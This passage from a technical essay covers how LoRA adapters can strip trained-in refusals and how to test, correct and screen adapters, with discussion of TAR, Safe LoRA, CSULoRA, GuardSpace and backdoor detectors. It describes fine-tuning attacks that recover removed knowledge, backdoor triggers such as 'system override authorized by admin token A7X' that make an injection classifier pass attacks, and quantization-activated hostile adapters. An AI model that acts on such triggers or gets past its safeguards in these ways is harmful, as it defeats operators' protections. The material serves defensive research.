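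The study ran each combination only once, used a single harmful dataset, and tested Booster but not TAR, SEAM or LoX. It measured the models' behaviour but didn't check whether their weights had left the region a defence was meant to protect, so the explanation fits the results but remains unproven. Even if the explanation is wrong, a defence that survives 500 steps may fail after 3,000, and the person training the adapter chooses how many steps to run.

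### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

All the methods above leave the dangerous ability in the model and make it harder to recover. Filtering the pretraining data reduces how much of that ability the model learns, so there is less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to build tamper resistance into open-weight models.

In an outside comparison, Rosati and colleagues trained a strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model and a range of others on biological material and counted the steps each needed to score above 60% on the biology part of WMDP.

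| Model | Score before | Steps at learning rate 0.00001 | Steps at learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with knowledge removed by RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| Llama protected by TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 41% | not reached in 510 | 126 |

At the higher learning rate, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as the one protected by TAR. At the lower rate, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps. No other defence in the comparison came close, apart from SpecDef, which wrecks the model.

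Some of this advantage may not come from filtering. The filtered model is not a version of Llama, and Rosati and colleagues note that even its unfiltered counterpart needs a learning rate of at least 0.00001 to learn effectively. The filtered model's initial score of 41% was also well above chance, so it could already answer some of the questions. And 126 steps is not many. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences withstood several hundred in outside tests.

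The gap may widen if owners combine filtering with Glarou and Jaggi's technique of pushing the model away from the subject throughout pretraining.

Filtering the base model's training data is a particularly good defence against adapters, because it is the only approach where an adapter's limited capacity matters. Whoever trains the adapter also has to collect the text to train it on.

Filtering the training data works only for knowledge that the owner can identify and do without. It doesn't make refusals or values more durable, and a model without knowledge of pathogens can still write a threatening letter. Skills with both good and bad uses, such as programming, are hard to leave out. Filtering also can't stop a user from pasting a technical document into the prompt and asking a capable model to explain it.

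### What a higher cost is worth

Most people who develop these defences don't claim that removal is impossible. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, because one who could afford a large fraction of the cost of pretraining could build an unsafe model from scratch. They also argue that model developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a safeguard anyone can remove in a few steps may not meet it.

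Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns removing the behaviour by accident, from security, which concerns removing it on purpose. Slowing down training can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted a weapon.

There is a good argument for increasing the training needed to remove behaviour from a base model, but the increases so far are small. Sixty-six training steps instead of ten still take far less compute than pretraining. Adapters weaken the argument further because they are easy to share. Deterring almost all attackers achieves little if one publishes a working adapter, because everyone else can then use it without training their own.

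The case for protecting the base model is much stronger when the owner's customers train their own adapters for honest purposes. Those customers will not search for the most damaging settings, and they have no reason to keep training once their task works. SpecDef and DLR-Lock would hinder their training, but tuned versions of Booster or LoX might prevent much accidental damage with a modest loss of ability. The benefit varied so much between base models that the owner would have to measure it on its own model, with training data like the customers'.

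## Testing whether the behaviour survives

The owner can test whether a behaviour will last by attaching adapters to the base model and counting how often the behaviour still appears. Small choices in the set-up can make a fragile behaviour look durable, so it helps to write down what counts as survival before anyone sees a result.

### Defining the behaviour and how to score it

The definition should cover both the inputs that must trigger the behaviour and those that must not. For refusal, it might require the model to decline requests for help with weapons, whether in English or Spanish, and whether at the start of a conversation or after ten messages, while still answering ordinary chemistry questions.

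The owner also needs a threat model, which states who might adapt the model and with what access, skill and budget. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks. The owner can make a similarly limited claim that a tester can check, such as "Refusals survive adapters of rank 64 or less, trained for up to 3,000 steps on customer-support data."

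Scoring by exact match can overstate how well a backdoor has been removed. In one common experimental backdoor, the trigger makes the model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that", and the attack success rate counts only that exact sentence, so a model that switches to "We are sorry" counts as cured. A 2026 replication of two methods for removing this backdoor graded the answers by quality instead. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the better method cut the attack success rate by 95%. But even at the layer where answer quality was highest, only 30% of prompts with the trigger got a good answer, compared with 66% without the trigger, so the method restored less than half of the model's normal performance. The exact-match score was best at a different layer, where 70% of the answers were a slightly reworded apology.

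Neither method used an adapter, but the same scoring rule would produce wrong results for adapters too. When the installed behaviour is a safeguard, the rule gives the opposite error. If an adapter makes the model answer in French, a program that searches for "I'm sorry" will report that the refusals have gone, even if the model still refuses in French.

The answer format also affects the score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, studied models trained to forget dangerous biology, a process called unlearning. With a specially optimised string of text before each question, one such model appeared to score 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer. When it had to write out its answer, it scored 26.3%, about the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues found the opposite with the first release of a model protected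 by TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks. It scored about 25% by answer letter, but over 45% when they used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The safest choice is to test in the format users will see and in at least one other.

### Measuring the base model first

The tester next runs the base model alone on all the prompts, several times if its output is partly random. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave the same models 440 unsafe requests five times. The scores varied enough to affect conclusions, and generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the base models. Without repeated runs, a tester could mistake this variation for the effect of an adapter.

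The test should use the exact base model that the owner will release. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 small base models, twice each with different random seeds. They tried thousands of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. Two copies that shared a base model failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. When the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.81. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but only 27% of pairs from separate runs. Hard prompts that the owner collected for last year's model may therefore miss the weak points of this year's, even if the training recipe hasn't changed.

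### Mounting ordinary task adapters

The task adapters should resemble those that customers will train and should vary in purpose. One might add facts about a product, while another changes the tone of every answer. Including an adapter with a broad but unrelated effect, such as making the model talk like a pirate, tests whether the behaviour is fragile in general.

An adapter trained on the model's own answers is a useful control. When Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own answers, it ended up much less harmful than when they trained it on human answers to the same questions. Training itself evidently did little damage, and most of the harm came from the new content or style of the human answers.

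Tests should vary the adapter's rank, which limits whether it can exactly cancel the trained-in weight change but not whether it can override the behaviour. A behaviour that survives at rank 16 may therefore not survive at rank 64. Tests should also vary which layers are adapted, since attention-only adapters learn less and so test the behaviour less severely. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares ranks 16 and 64, with adapters on two attention matrices or on all the linear ones, and reports that the effect on safety varied widely with the set-up, including the model and the data.

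Learning rate is probably the easiest setting to get wrong. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), ordinary LoRA averaged 55 on a group of language tasks at the lowest learning rate and 80 at a rate of 0.0001. An adapter trained at the lowest rate might fail to remove a safeguard only because it had learned so little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends a learning rate about ten times that used for full fine-tuning, and warns that people often forget to raise it when they switch to LoRA.

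The best learning rate can also depend on rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that, depending on how the adapter is initialised and scaled, the best rate is either about the same at every rank or inversely proportional to rank. In the second case, a rank-64 adapter needs a quarter of the rate that suits rank 16. A tester who used one rate for both could easily mistake bad tuning for an effect of rank. Researchers have made similar errors. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluates ten LoRA methods and concludes that poorly chosen learning rates had created a false impression of progress. The tester should tune the rate separately for each rank, and count an adapter as a fair test only if it has learned its own task.

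Measuring the behaviour throughout training, as the testing framework *TamperTest* does, also helps, because some backdoors disappear early and return later. Finally, the tester should repeat each run with several random seeds. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model five times with the same data and settings but different seeds, and after four passes through the data, its compliance with unsafe requests ranged from 73% to 82%.

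### Stressing the model

If the threat model includes people who want to remove the behaviour, the tester has to try to remove it too. Clever prompts are not enough, because they reveal only failures that somebody has found. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with tampering in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had apparently forgotten dangerous biological knowledge, then tried to recover it.

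The most successful unlearning method lowered accuracy on biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28%, so prompting alone would have made the knowledge look gone. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning (with LoRA or on all the weights) did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples.

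These results also matter to an owner who keeps the weights private. On 60 of the 65 models, fine-tuning did at least as well as prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might do, although the gap between 28% and 66% suggests it may greatly overestimate the danger. All the models came from a single Llama model, so the pattern may differ for other base models. For an owner who allows adapters, fine-tuning tests the threat directly.

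A fine-tuning test can still miss failures. Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal vectors for harmful answers towards random noise. Its developers had always kept the training examples in the same order in their tests, so every repeat gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst runs at two learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

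TAR had the same problem. Its developers reported that two fine-tuning attacks had failed completely and that a third had raised accuracy on biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of every attack exceeded 60%. The attacks became more reliable when the researchers used a standard training program or changed the learning-rate schedule. They found that TAR made the first few training steps so large that they could wreck the model. Much of TAR's apparent durability seemed to depend on this instability, which steadier training avoided. A tester should therefore find out how a defence works and include a test aimed at its likely weak point.

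It is better to report the worst result for each kind of adaptation as well as the average, because an average can hide failures. TAR's developers reported an average over many attacks. Qi and colleagues count 28, only two of which used LoRA, and both broke the safeguard. Those two hardly affected the average, but an owner who expects people to use adapters should care most about them.

The worst result from many runs is partly due to chance, so the tester should measure that adapter again on fresh prompts. A successful stress test also produces a working hostile adapter, so the tester should train adapters on isolated machines, limit who can use them and delete them afterwards. Where possible, the tester can avoid creating a dangerous model by using harmless stand-ins such as Proud and Fram's geography questions.

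### Tests that teach what they measure

Sometimes a model's owner wants to know whether a removal erased a behaviour or only hid it. If further training brings the behaviour back, that doesn't prove it was only hidden, because the training may have taught it afresh.

Feng and colleagues showed this with questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before the authors were invented, so its training data couldn't have included them. After training on questions about some of the authors, the model got better at multiple-choice questions about the others, apparently because the questions shared patterns that made some answers possible to guess.

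A prompt can supply answers too. In an earlier study that Feng and colleagues examined, a 100-token prefix raised a model's score on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Each question has four possible answers, so specifying one takes two bits, and getting 55% of them right takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and can carry about 15 bits, so the prefix can hold about 1,500 bits. This makes the result hard to interpret, although it doesn't prove that the prefix contained the answers. In their own experiment, Feng and colleagues optimised a prefix on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the test. Adding that prefix to the original model's prompts raised its score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had trained that model to forget anything.

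This complicates another finding by Qi and colleagues. They trained the model on biology text chosen to exclude the knowledge that TAR was supposed to have removed, and this recovered much of that knowledge. They argue that unrelated training couldn't restore the knowledge unless it was still in the model. That is plausible, but the text may have helped the model answer multiple-choice biology questions in other ways.

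As a control, the tester can give the same training to a comparable model that never had the knowledge or behaviour. If the control rises from 25% to 30% and the tested model from 25% to 60%, the training probably explains about 5 points of the tested model's rise, and the other 30 are evidence that something remained in the weights. For an installed behaviour, the owner can often use a copy of the model from before the installation as the control. Feng and colleagues also recommend stating a limit on how much information a test may add.

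The control matters less in tests of whether a safeguard will survive hostile adapters, because the people who train those adapters are free to teach the model whatever they like.

### Measuring general ability at the same time

The tester should measure the behaviour and general ability on the same adapted model, with the same settings. Otherwise, the report might combine the harmfulness of one run with the ability of another, even though no single model had both.

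Setting the capability limit in advance prevents testers from choosing the limit that gives the answer they prefer. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit in TamperBench from a 10% loss to a 20% loss, the worst harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for two small Qwen models. The same runs can therefore make a safeguard look more or less durable, depending on the limit.

One test of ability is rarely enough. Qi and colleagues found that the second release of the TAR model scored 55% on MMLU, compared with 66% without TAR. Its score on school mathematics fell much further, from 74% to 5%. It also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made simple, harmless changes to several unlearning benchmarks, which exposed hidden damage in some cases and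 supposedly forgotten information in others. Tests should cover tasks close to the protected subject as well as unrelated ones.

### Testing the deployed version and detaching the adapter

The final measurements should use the exact combination that will run, including the base model, every mounted adapter, the system prompt and the numerical format. Deltas from several adapters add together, and rounding can discard part of a delta when it is merged into the base weights. Che and colleagues also cite evidence that unlearning can be brittle under quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely. Passing a test at 16-bit precision is therefore weak evidence that a 4-bit version would pass.

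The tester then detaches the adapter, clears the server's stored intermediate results and starts a new conversation. Comparing checksums, short codes computed from the weights, before and after the test will reveal any change to the base. The checksums should cover the weights in memory as well as the file on disk, because a program can merge an adapter into the loaded copy without changing the file. The tester also reruns the original prompts. If the answers differ by more than they did between repeated runs of the base alone, something has gone wrong, perhaps because the program merged the adapter instead of mounting it or left a second adapter attached.

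### An invented example

Suppose an owner tests a behaviour on 300 prompts and allows adaptation to reduce general ability by at most 10%. The base model scores 60 on a test of general ability, so an adapted model must score at least 54. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Prompts with the behaviour | Ability score | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 294 (98%) | 60.0 | none |
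| With a customer-support adapter | 291 (97%) | 59.4 | 1% |
| With a moderate stress adapter | 210 (70%) | 55.8 | 7% |
| With a strong stress adapter | 60 (20%) | 45.0 | 25% |

The customer-support adapter left the behaviour almost intact: 294 of the 300 prompts produced it without the adapter and 291 with it. If only three prompts changed, and all three lost the behaviour, this is weak evidence of any effect, because three random changes would all go the same way one time in four. But the total would also be 291 if 8 prompts had lost the behaviour and 5 of the 6 that lacked it had gained it. The adapter would then have changed 13 results instead of 3, so the tester should compare the results prompt by prompt.

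The moderate stress adapter removed the behaviour from 84 prompts and stayed within the limit, so this is a valid partial removal. An owner might accept 70% removal of a preferred writing style, but not of refusals to help with weapons.

The strong stress adapter removed much more of the behaviour, but it doesn't count as a successful removal because the model's score fell well below the minimum of 54. The tester should measure an earlier version of the same adapter, and the same adapter at a lower strength, before concluding that the behaviour survived. Either might remove nearly as much of the behaviour while keeping the score at 54 or above.

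The capability limit is also the wrong standard for deciding whether to deploy an adapter. If a customer's adapter had this effect, the model would be damaged and would lack its safeguard on 240 of 300 prompts, and the owner should reject the adapter for both reasons.

### How much 300 successes can prove

Now suppose that another adapter leaves the behaviour intact on all 300 prompts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 300 independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

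p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the behaviour never appears in about 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million relevant requests would produce about 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and the rewordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 9.5%.

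The number of trained adapters matters separately from the number of prompts, because testing one adapter on 300 prompts gives little information about the next adapter. If a tester trains five adapters with different seeds and the behaviour survives all five, the failure rate among adapters trained that way could still be as high as 45% by the same formula. Five seeds are therefore enough to reveal a very unreliable safeguard, but a tester needs more to show that a safeguard is reliable.

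These bounds all assume that future prompts and adapters will come from the same range as those in the test. Someone trying to remove the behaviour will look for the cases where it fails, and a failure rate of 1% leaves many such cases.

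## Checking adapters and controlling which are mounted

Testing an adapter is useful only to someone who can act on the results. An operator who runs the model on its own servers can refuse an adapter, alter it before use, or detach it when something goes wrong. A developer who has released the weights cannot, because anyone with a copy can mount any adapter.

Other people have partial control. A company that serves an open-weight model to customers is the operator of its own copy, whatever the original developer can control. A website that hosts adapters can scan each file on upload, but can't stop people from sharing it elsewhere. An operator that trains adapters on customers' data has the most control, because it can constrain the training as well as inspect the result. The developer of released weights can still publish test prompts and correction tools, but relies on others to use them.

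### Projecting an adapter onto the alignment change

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct a finished adapter without any further training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights of the base model from those of the chat model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V is the installed delta D from the earlier calculations, except that it includes everything the model learned in chat training as well as refusals. Hsu and colleagues suspect that an adapter weakens refusals when its delta X points in directions that V doesn't use. They therefore replace X with the closest matrix that writes only to V's output directions. Such a matrix has the form VM. The squared Frobenius norm of X − VM is smallest when Vᵀ(X − VM) = 0, which gives M = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀX. The corrected delta is then

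ĈX, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Suppose V writes only to the first two of three output coordinates, and a rank-1 adapter writes along (3, 0, 4). The correction keeps (3, 0, 0).

Correcting every layer would destroy much of what the adapter learned, so Safe LoRA corrects only layers where the cosine similarity between X and ĈX is below a threshold τ. For an exact projection, this similarity is ‖ĈX‖/‖X‖, the fraction of the delta's length that the projection keeps. In the example, it is 0.6. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA would leave this adapter unchanged. An adapter that writes along (1, 0, 3) has a similarity of 0.32, so Safe LoRA would reduce it to (1, 0, 0).

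When V is square, as it is for the Llama-2-7B matrices in the experiments, VᵀV has an inverse only if V has full rank. Ĉ is then the identity matrix, and the correction does nothing. Hsu and colleagues report that this version nevertheless reduced harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, so their computation must have differed from the formula, perhaps through rounding.

They mostly use a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, which is not a projection. It multiplies the adapter's output along each of V's singular directions by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is that direction's singular value. If V has singular values of 4, 2 and 1, the multipliers are about 3.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing V by ten would divide each multiplier by ten. The substitute therefore gives more weight to V's strong directions, but it also rescales the whole adapter by an amount that depends on how far chat training moved the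 weights, and if they moved little, most of the adapter is removed.

In one of the main results, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 96% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and its conversation score fell to 4.5 out of 10. Correcting every layer brought these figures to 3% and 6.3. The original model had the same figures, so detaching the adapter would have worked just as well.

Hsu and colleagues got better evidence from a mixed dataset. They trained the same model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and the 100 harmful examples, then corrected only seven of the 64 adapted matrices. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from 45% to 9%. Its summary score, which was 34 before training, fell from 50.7 to 49.8 after the correction. Most of the harm was apparently concentrated in a few matrices that contributed little to summarising. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, needed corrections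 to about 35% of its matrices.

The method also misses adapters that cancel refusals by subtracting D. Because V is D, such an adapter writes only to V's output directions, so its similarity is 1 and the exact projection leaves it unchanged. Safe LoRA is therefore better suited to adapters that override refusals by adding new directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that ordinary adapter training tends to add new directions. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it.

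### Shrinking the doubtful parts

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, reduce the doubtful parts of an adapter instead of deleting them, and look at the inputs it reads as well as the outputs it writes. They keep only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its squared norm, which avoids the full-rank problem. Let L be the projector onto the output directions they keep and R the projector onto the input directions. The adapter's delta then splits into four parts:

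X = LXR + LX(I − R) + (I − L)XR + (I − L)X(I − R)

LXR reads and writes only along directions that V also uses, and CSULoRA leaves it unchanged. It replaces each of the other parts, X_b, with the matrix Y that minimises

½‖Y − X_b‖² + (λ_b/2)‖Y‖²

The first term penalises changes to the adapter, and the second penalises whatever remains of the doubtful part. Setting the derivative to zero gives Y − X_b + λ_bY = 0, so

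Y = X_b/(1 + λ_b)

The four parts are orthogonal, so each can be solved separately. The penalty λ_b for a part is its squared norm divided by a reference value, which is the squared norm of LXR plus 5% of the total squared norm. If LXR has a squared norm of 6 and the other three parts have squared norms of 2, 2 and 10, the reference value is 6 + 1 = 7. The two parts with squared norm 2 shrink to 78% of their strength, and the part with squared norm 10 shrinks to 41%. An adapter that lies entirely outside V's directions keeps 1/21 of its strength.

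The result can have up to twice the adapter's original rank, so the last step uses the Eckart–Young theorem to find the closest matrix of the original rank. Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA fails to correct an adapter that subtracts V's strongest directions, because such an adapter lies within the part CSULoRA leaves unchanged.

### Making an adapter inactive on harmful prompts

An operator who controls the training can instead restrict the inputs that an adapter can respond to. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called GuardSpace. They run a few hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the vectors entering each layer.

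The earlier calculation used Π, the projector onto the inputs where a behaviour appears, to build an adapter that cancels the behaviour on those inputs. GuardSpace uses the complementary projector N = I − Π, and the layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BANx

For any recorded input x, Πx = x, so Nx = 0. The adapter therefore adds nothing, whatever the trained values of A and B.

To compute N, the method averages xxᵀ over the recorded inputs and finds the eigenvectors q whose eigenvalue is zero. Each eigenvalue is the average of (qᵀx)², so when it is zero, q is at right angles to every recorded input. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space, and N projects onto it.

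If all the recorded inputs are multiples of (1, 1, 1), then N has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else. It sends (1, 1, 1) to zero and leaves (1, −1, 0) unchanged. If a new harmful prompt produces (1.1, 1, 0.9), the adapter receives only (0.1, 0, −0.1). The protection therefore extends to harmful prompts whose internal vectors are similar to the recorded ones, but not to those whose vectors are quite different.

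A few hundred prompts can contain more words than the vectors have coordinates, so there may be no eigenvalue of exactly zero. A practical version presumably has to count very small eigenvalues as zero. Reserving more directions for safety also leaves fewer for the task. The recordings cover only prompts, so there is no exact guarantee for the later words of an answer.

GuardSpace also initialises the adapter from the parts of W that matter least for harmful prompts, but most of the safety benefit comes from the projector. For a Llama-2 adapter trained on school mathematics with both, a classifier flagged 3.6% of the model's answers to new harmful prompts as unsafe. The figure was 5.2% without the initialisation and 52% without the projector. An operator with many adapters on one base might prefer to skip the initialisation, because it also changes the frozen weights, and does so differently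 for each adapter. The operator can multiply N into A after training, which leaves an ordinary adapter file.

### Comparing the corrections

Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful answers, followed by the score on the adapter's own task. Unsafe examples made up 5% of the training data in the first two rows and 10% in the others. "Newer method" means CSULoRA in the first two rows and GuardSpace in the rest.

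| Model and task | Original model | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 2.7%, 73.6 | 60.6%, 83.0 | 62.1%, 80.9 | 1.7%, 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instructions | 2.5%, 76.5 | 48.9%, 84.4 | 4.0%, 85.1 | 1.4%, 85.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 2.4%, 13.8 | 56.0%, 23.8 | 36.0%, 23.6 | 3.6%, 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 4.8%, 49.0 | 30.0%, 66.4 | 10.4%, 50.4 | 3.2%, 65.4 |
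| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 2.0%, 77.2 | 50.0%, 69.8 | 6.0%, 77.0 | 2.8%, 70.2 |

Safe LoRA's results varied widely between models. It did not improve the safety of Llama-3.2-3B but worked well on Gemma-3-4B. On Qwen, it reduced harmful answers but also removed nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, which again suggests that the correction mostly removed the adapter. Safe LoRA's developers chose the threshold separately for each model and dataset, whereas Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a default value of 0.5.

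CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than before training. On Llama, it removed 3.8 of the 9.4 points that the adapter had gained on its task, or about 40%, and on Gemma it removed none. The safety figures come from a program that searches for refusal phrases, so they don't measure how harmful the remaining answers were. GuardSpace scored at most one point below the ordinary adapter. The two newer methods have not been compared on the same models, and their developers reported these results.

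Safe LoRA and CSULoRA need both the aligned model and the base it came from. The model's owner has both, but anyone else needs the developer to have published them. They also have to trust the aligned model, because if it contains a backdoor, V contains it too and the correction will treat the backdoor's directions as safe. GuardSpace needs only the aligned model and a few hundred suitable prompts. With 120 prompts, the unsafe rate for the Llama-2 mathematics adapter was about 25%, and with more than 220 it was 4% to 6%. But GuardSpace can't repair an adapter that somebody else has already trained.

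In principle, all three methods could protect installed behaviours other than refusal. The owner would compute V from copies of the model before and after the behaviour was installed, or record inputs from prompts that should produce it. The experiments covered only safety, so an owner would have to test the methods on other behaviours.

### Screening adapters by their weights

Correcting an adapter to preserve refusals won't necessarily remove a backdoor in it. Someone who downloads an adapter usually can't see its training data, and an adapter with a backdoor can still perform its advertised task well.

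Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for signs of a backdoor without running the model. They take the adapter's deltas for the four attention matrices in one late layer and compute five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
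- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines the 20 numbers into one score. For each of three model families, it was calibrated on 400 clean adapters and 100 with backdoors. It then classified another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters without error.

With zero errors in 50 tests, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If 100 of the 100,000 adapters on a public site were hostile, the detector could raise nearly 5,800 false alarms at that rate. It could still be useful for choosing which adapters to examine more closely.

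The test was also rather easy. The new adapters used the same kinds of trigger and the same datasets as the calibration set, with different random seeds. They apparently changed only the attention matrices of the one layer that the detector examines, whereas most public adapters change every linear matrix in a block. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector, and acknowledge that an attacker who did might spread the change more evenly.

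*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model's instructions. The backdoored adapters labelled an injection harmless when a trigger phrase came before it. The paper's weight detector computes the size of the delta in each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and measures how much these sizes vary. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones.

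Four clean adapters are far too few to set a threshold. A fifth from the same training process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four, because each of the five is equally likely to score highest. The gap between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored one was only about 1%.

The detector also failed to carry over to other settings. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the smaller model, the threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An operator can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but would need clean examples for each base model and rank.

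Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoors concentrated the delta in a few strong directions, and that its size was a poor indicator. But in Lelle's adapters, size was the best indicator and concentration was nearly useless. The backdoors in the two studies did different things and changed different matrices, so each detector may have learned the signs of one way of making them.

Lelle also found that the trigger acted mainly through the feed-forward matrices. Replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers with those from a clean adapter cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. The same replacement for one type of attention matrix never brought it below 47%. A detector that checks only attention matrices could easily miss a backdoor like this.

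### Screening adapters by their behaviour

Lelle's other detector runs the adapted model. It places each of 21 short phrases before a set of known injections and records the share of injections that the model wrongly classifies as harmless. It then computes the mean of these rates and the gap between the highest rate and the mean. If one phrase makes the model miss every injection and the others cause no misses, the mean is 0.05 and the gap is 0.95. If ten phrases make it miss every injection, the mean is 0.48 and the gap is 0.52. The gap is therefore good for finding a backdoor that responds to very few phrases, while the mean is better for one that responds to many.

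The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of a numbered internet standard. When the phrases included other RFC citations but not the trigger itself, both measures caught all 30 backdoored adapters with no false alarms among the four clean ones. Without any RFC citations, the gap caught 25 and the mean caught 26. The backdoors in the adapters they missed worked only some of the time. On the larger Qwen model, the same gap threshold flagged all six backdoored adapters tested and passed the one clean adapter.

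The choice of phrases matters because the backdoor generalised to some phrases much more than to others. In one adapter, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number triggered it 90% of the time. Citations of other standards with the same structure triggered it only 17% of the time. The adapter had evidently learned to respond to the token "RFC" more than to the form of a technical citation.

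An operator therefore can't cover all technical citations by testing one or two examples. Testing phrases with many different words is better than testing many phrases built on the same pattern. The word that activates the backdoor may also not be the obvious one. In a small Llama model with the same trigger, the backdoor responded to almost any phrase that began with "per".

Some backdoors don't depend on a single word. Lelle trained three more adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". They responded to close variations, such as "approved" instead of "authorized", but almost never to other kinds of phrase. When the test phrases included nothing similar to the trigger, the gap was 0.019 to 0.031 for the backdoored adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap didn't distinguish them. The mean clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters.

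A behavioural test also needs a clear definition of bad behaviour. If an adapter calls a known injection harmless, it is plainly wrong, but it is much harder to say which answers from a general chat adapter reveal a backdoor. The operator can at least test the decisions where an error would do the most damage.

Using both kinds of detector makes sense because they can miss different adapters. Lelle's weight detector caught all the backdoors that the test phrases had missed. But flagging an adapter when either detector flags it also combines their false alarms, and the evidence for this combination comes from the same four clean adapters. Neither study tested attackers who knew about the detectors. An operator can make evasion harder by keeping its test phrases secret and changing them regularly, but passing both tests remains fairly weak evidence that an adapter is safe.

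### Adapters that change after merging or quantization

An adapter can pass every test on its own and still cause problems in another configuration. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which one hidden behaviour spread to many task adapters through merging, with no further training. Other hidden behaviours survived when users rescaled an adapter, combined it with others or moved it to a different base. Merging a suspicious adapter with several good ones is therefore not a reliable way to clean it.

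Merging also makes screening harder, because a weight detector may be unable to recover an adapter's delta once the adapter is merged into the base weights. An operator who plans to merge adapters should ask for the separate files, screen each one, and then test the merged result.

In their own experiments, Li, Zhu and colleagues created hostile adapters that behaved normally on the full-precision base but caused wrong decisions once the base was quantized (stored at lower precision). The supplier of the adapter didn't need to change the base or know exactly how the operator would quantize it.

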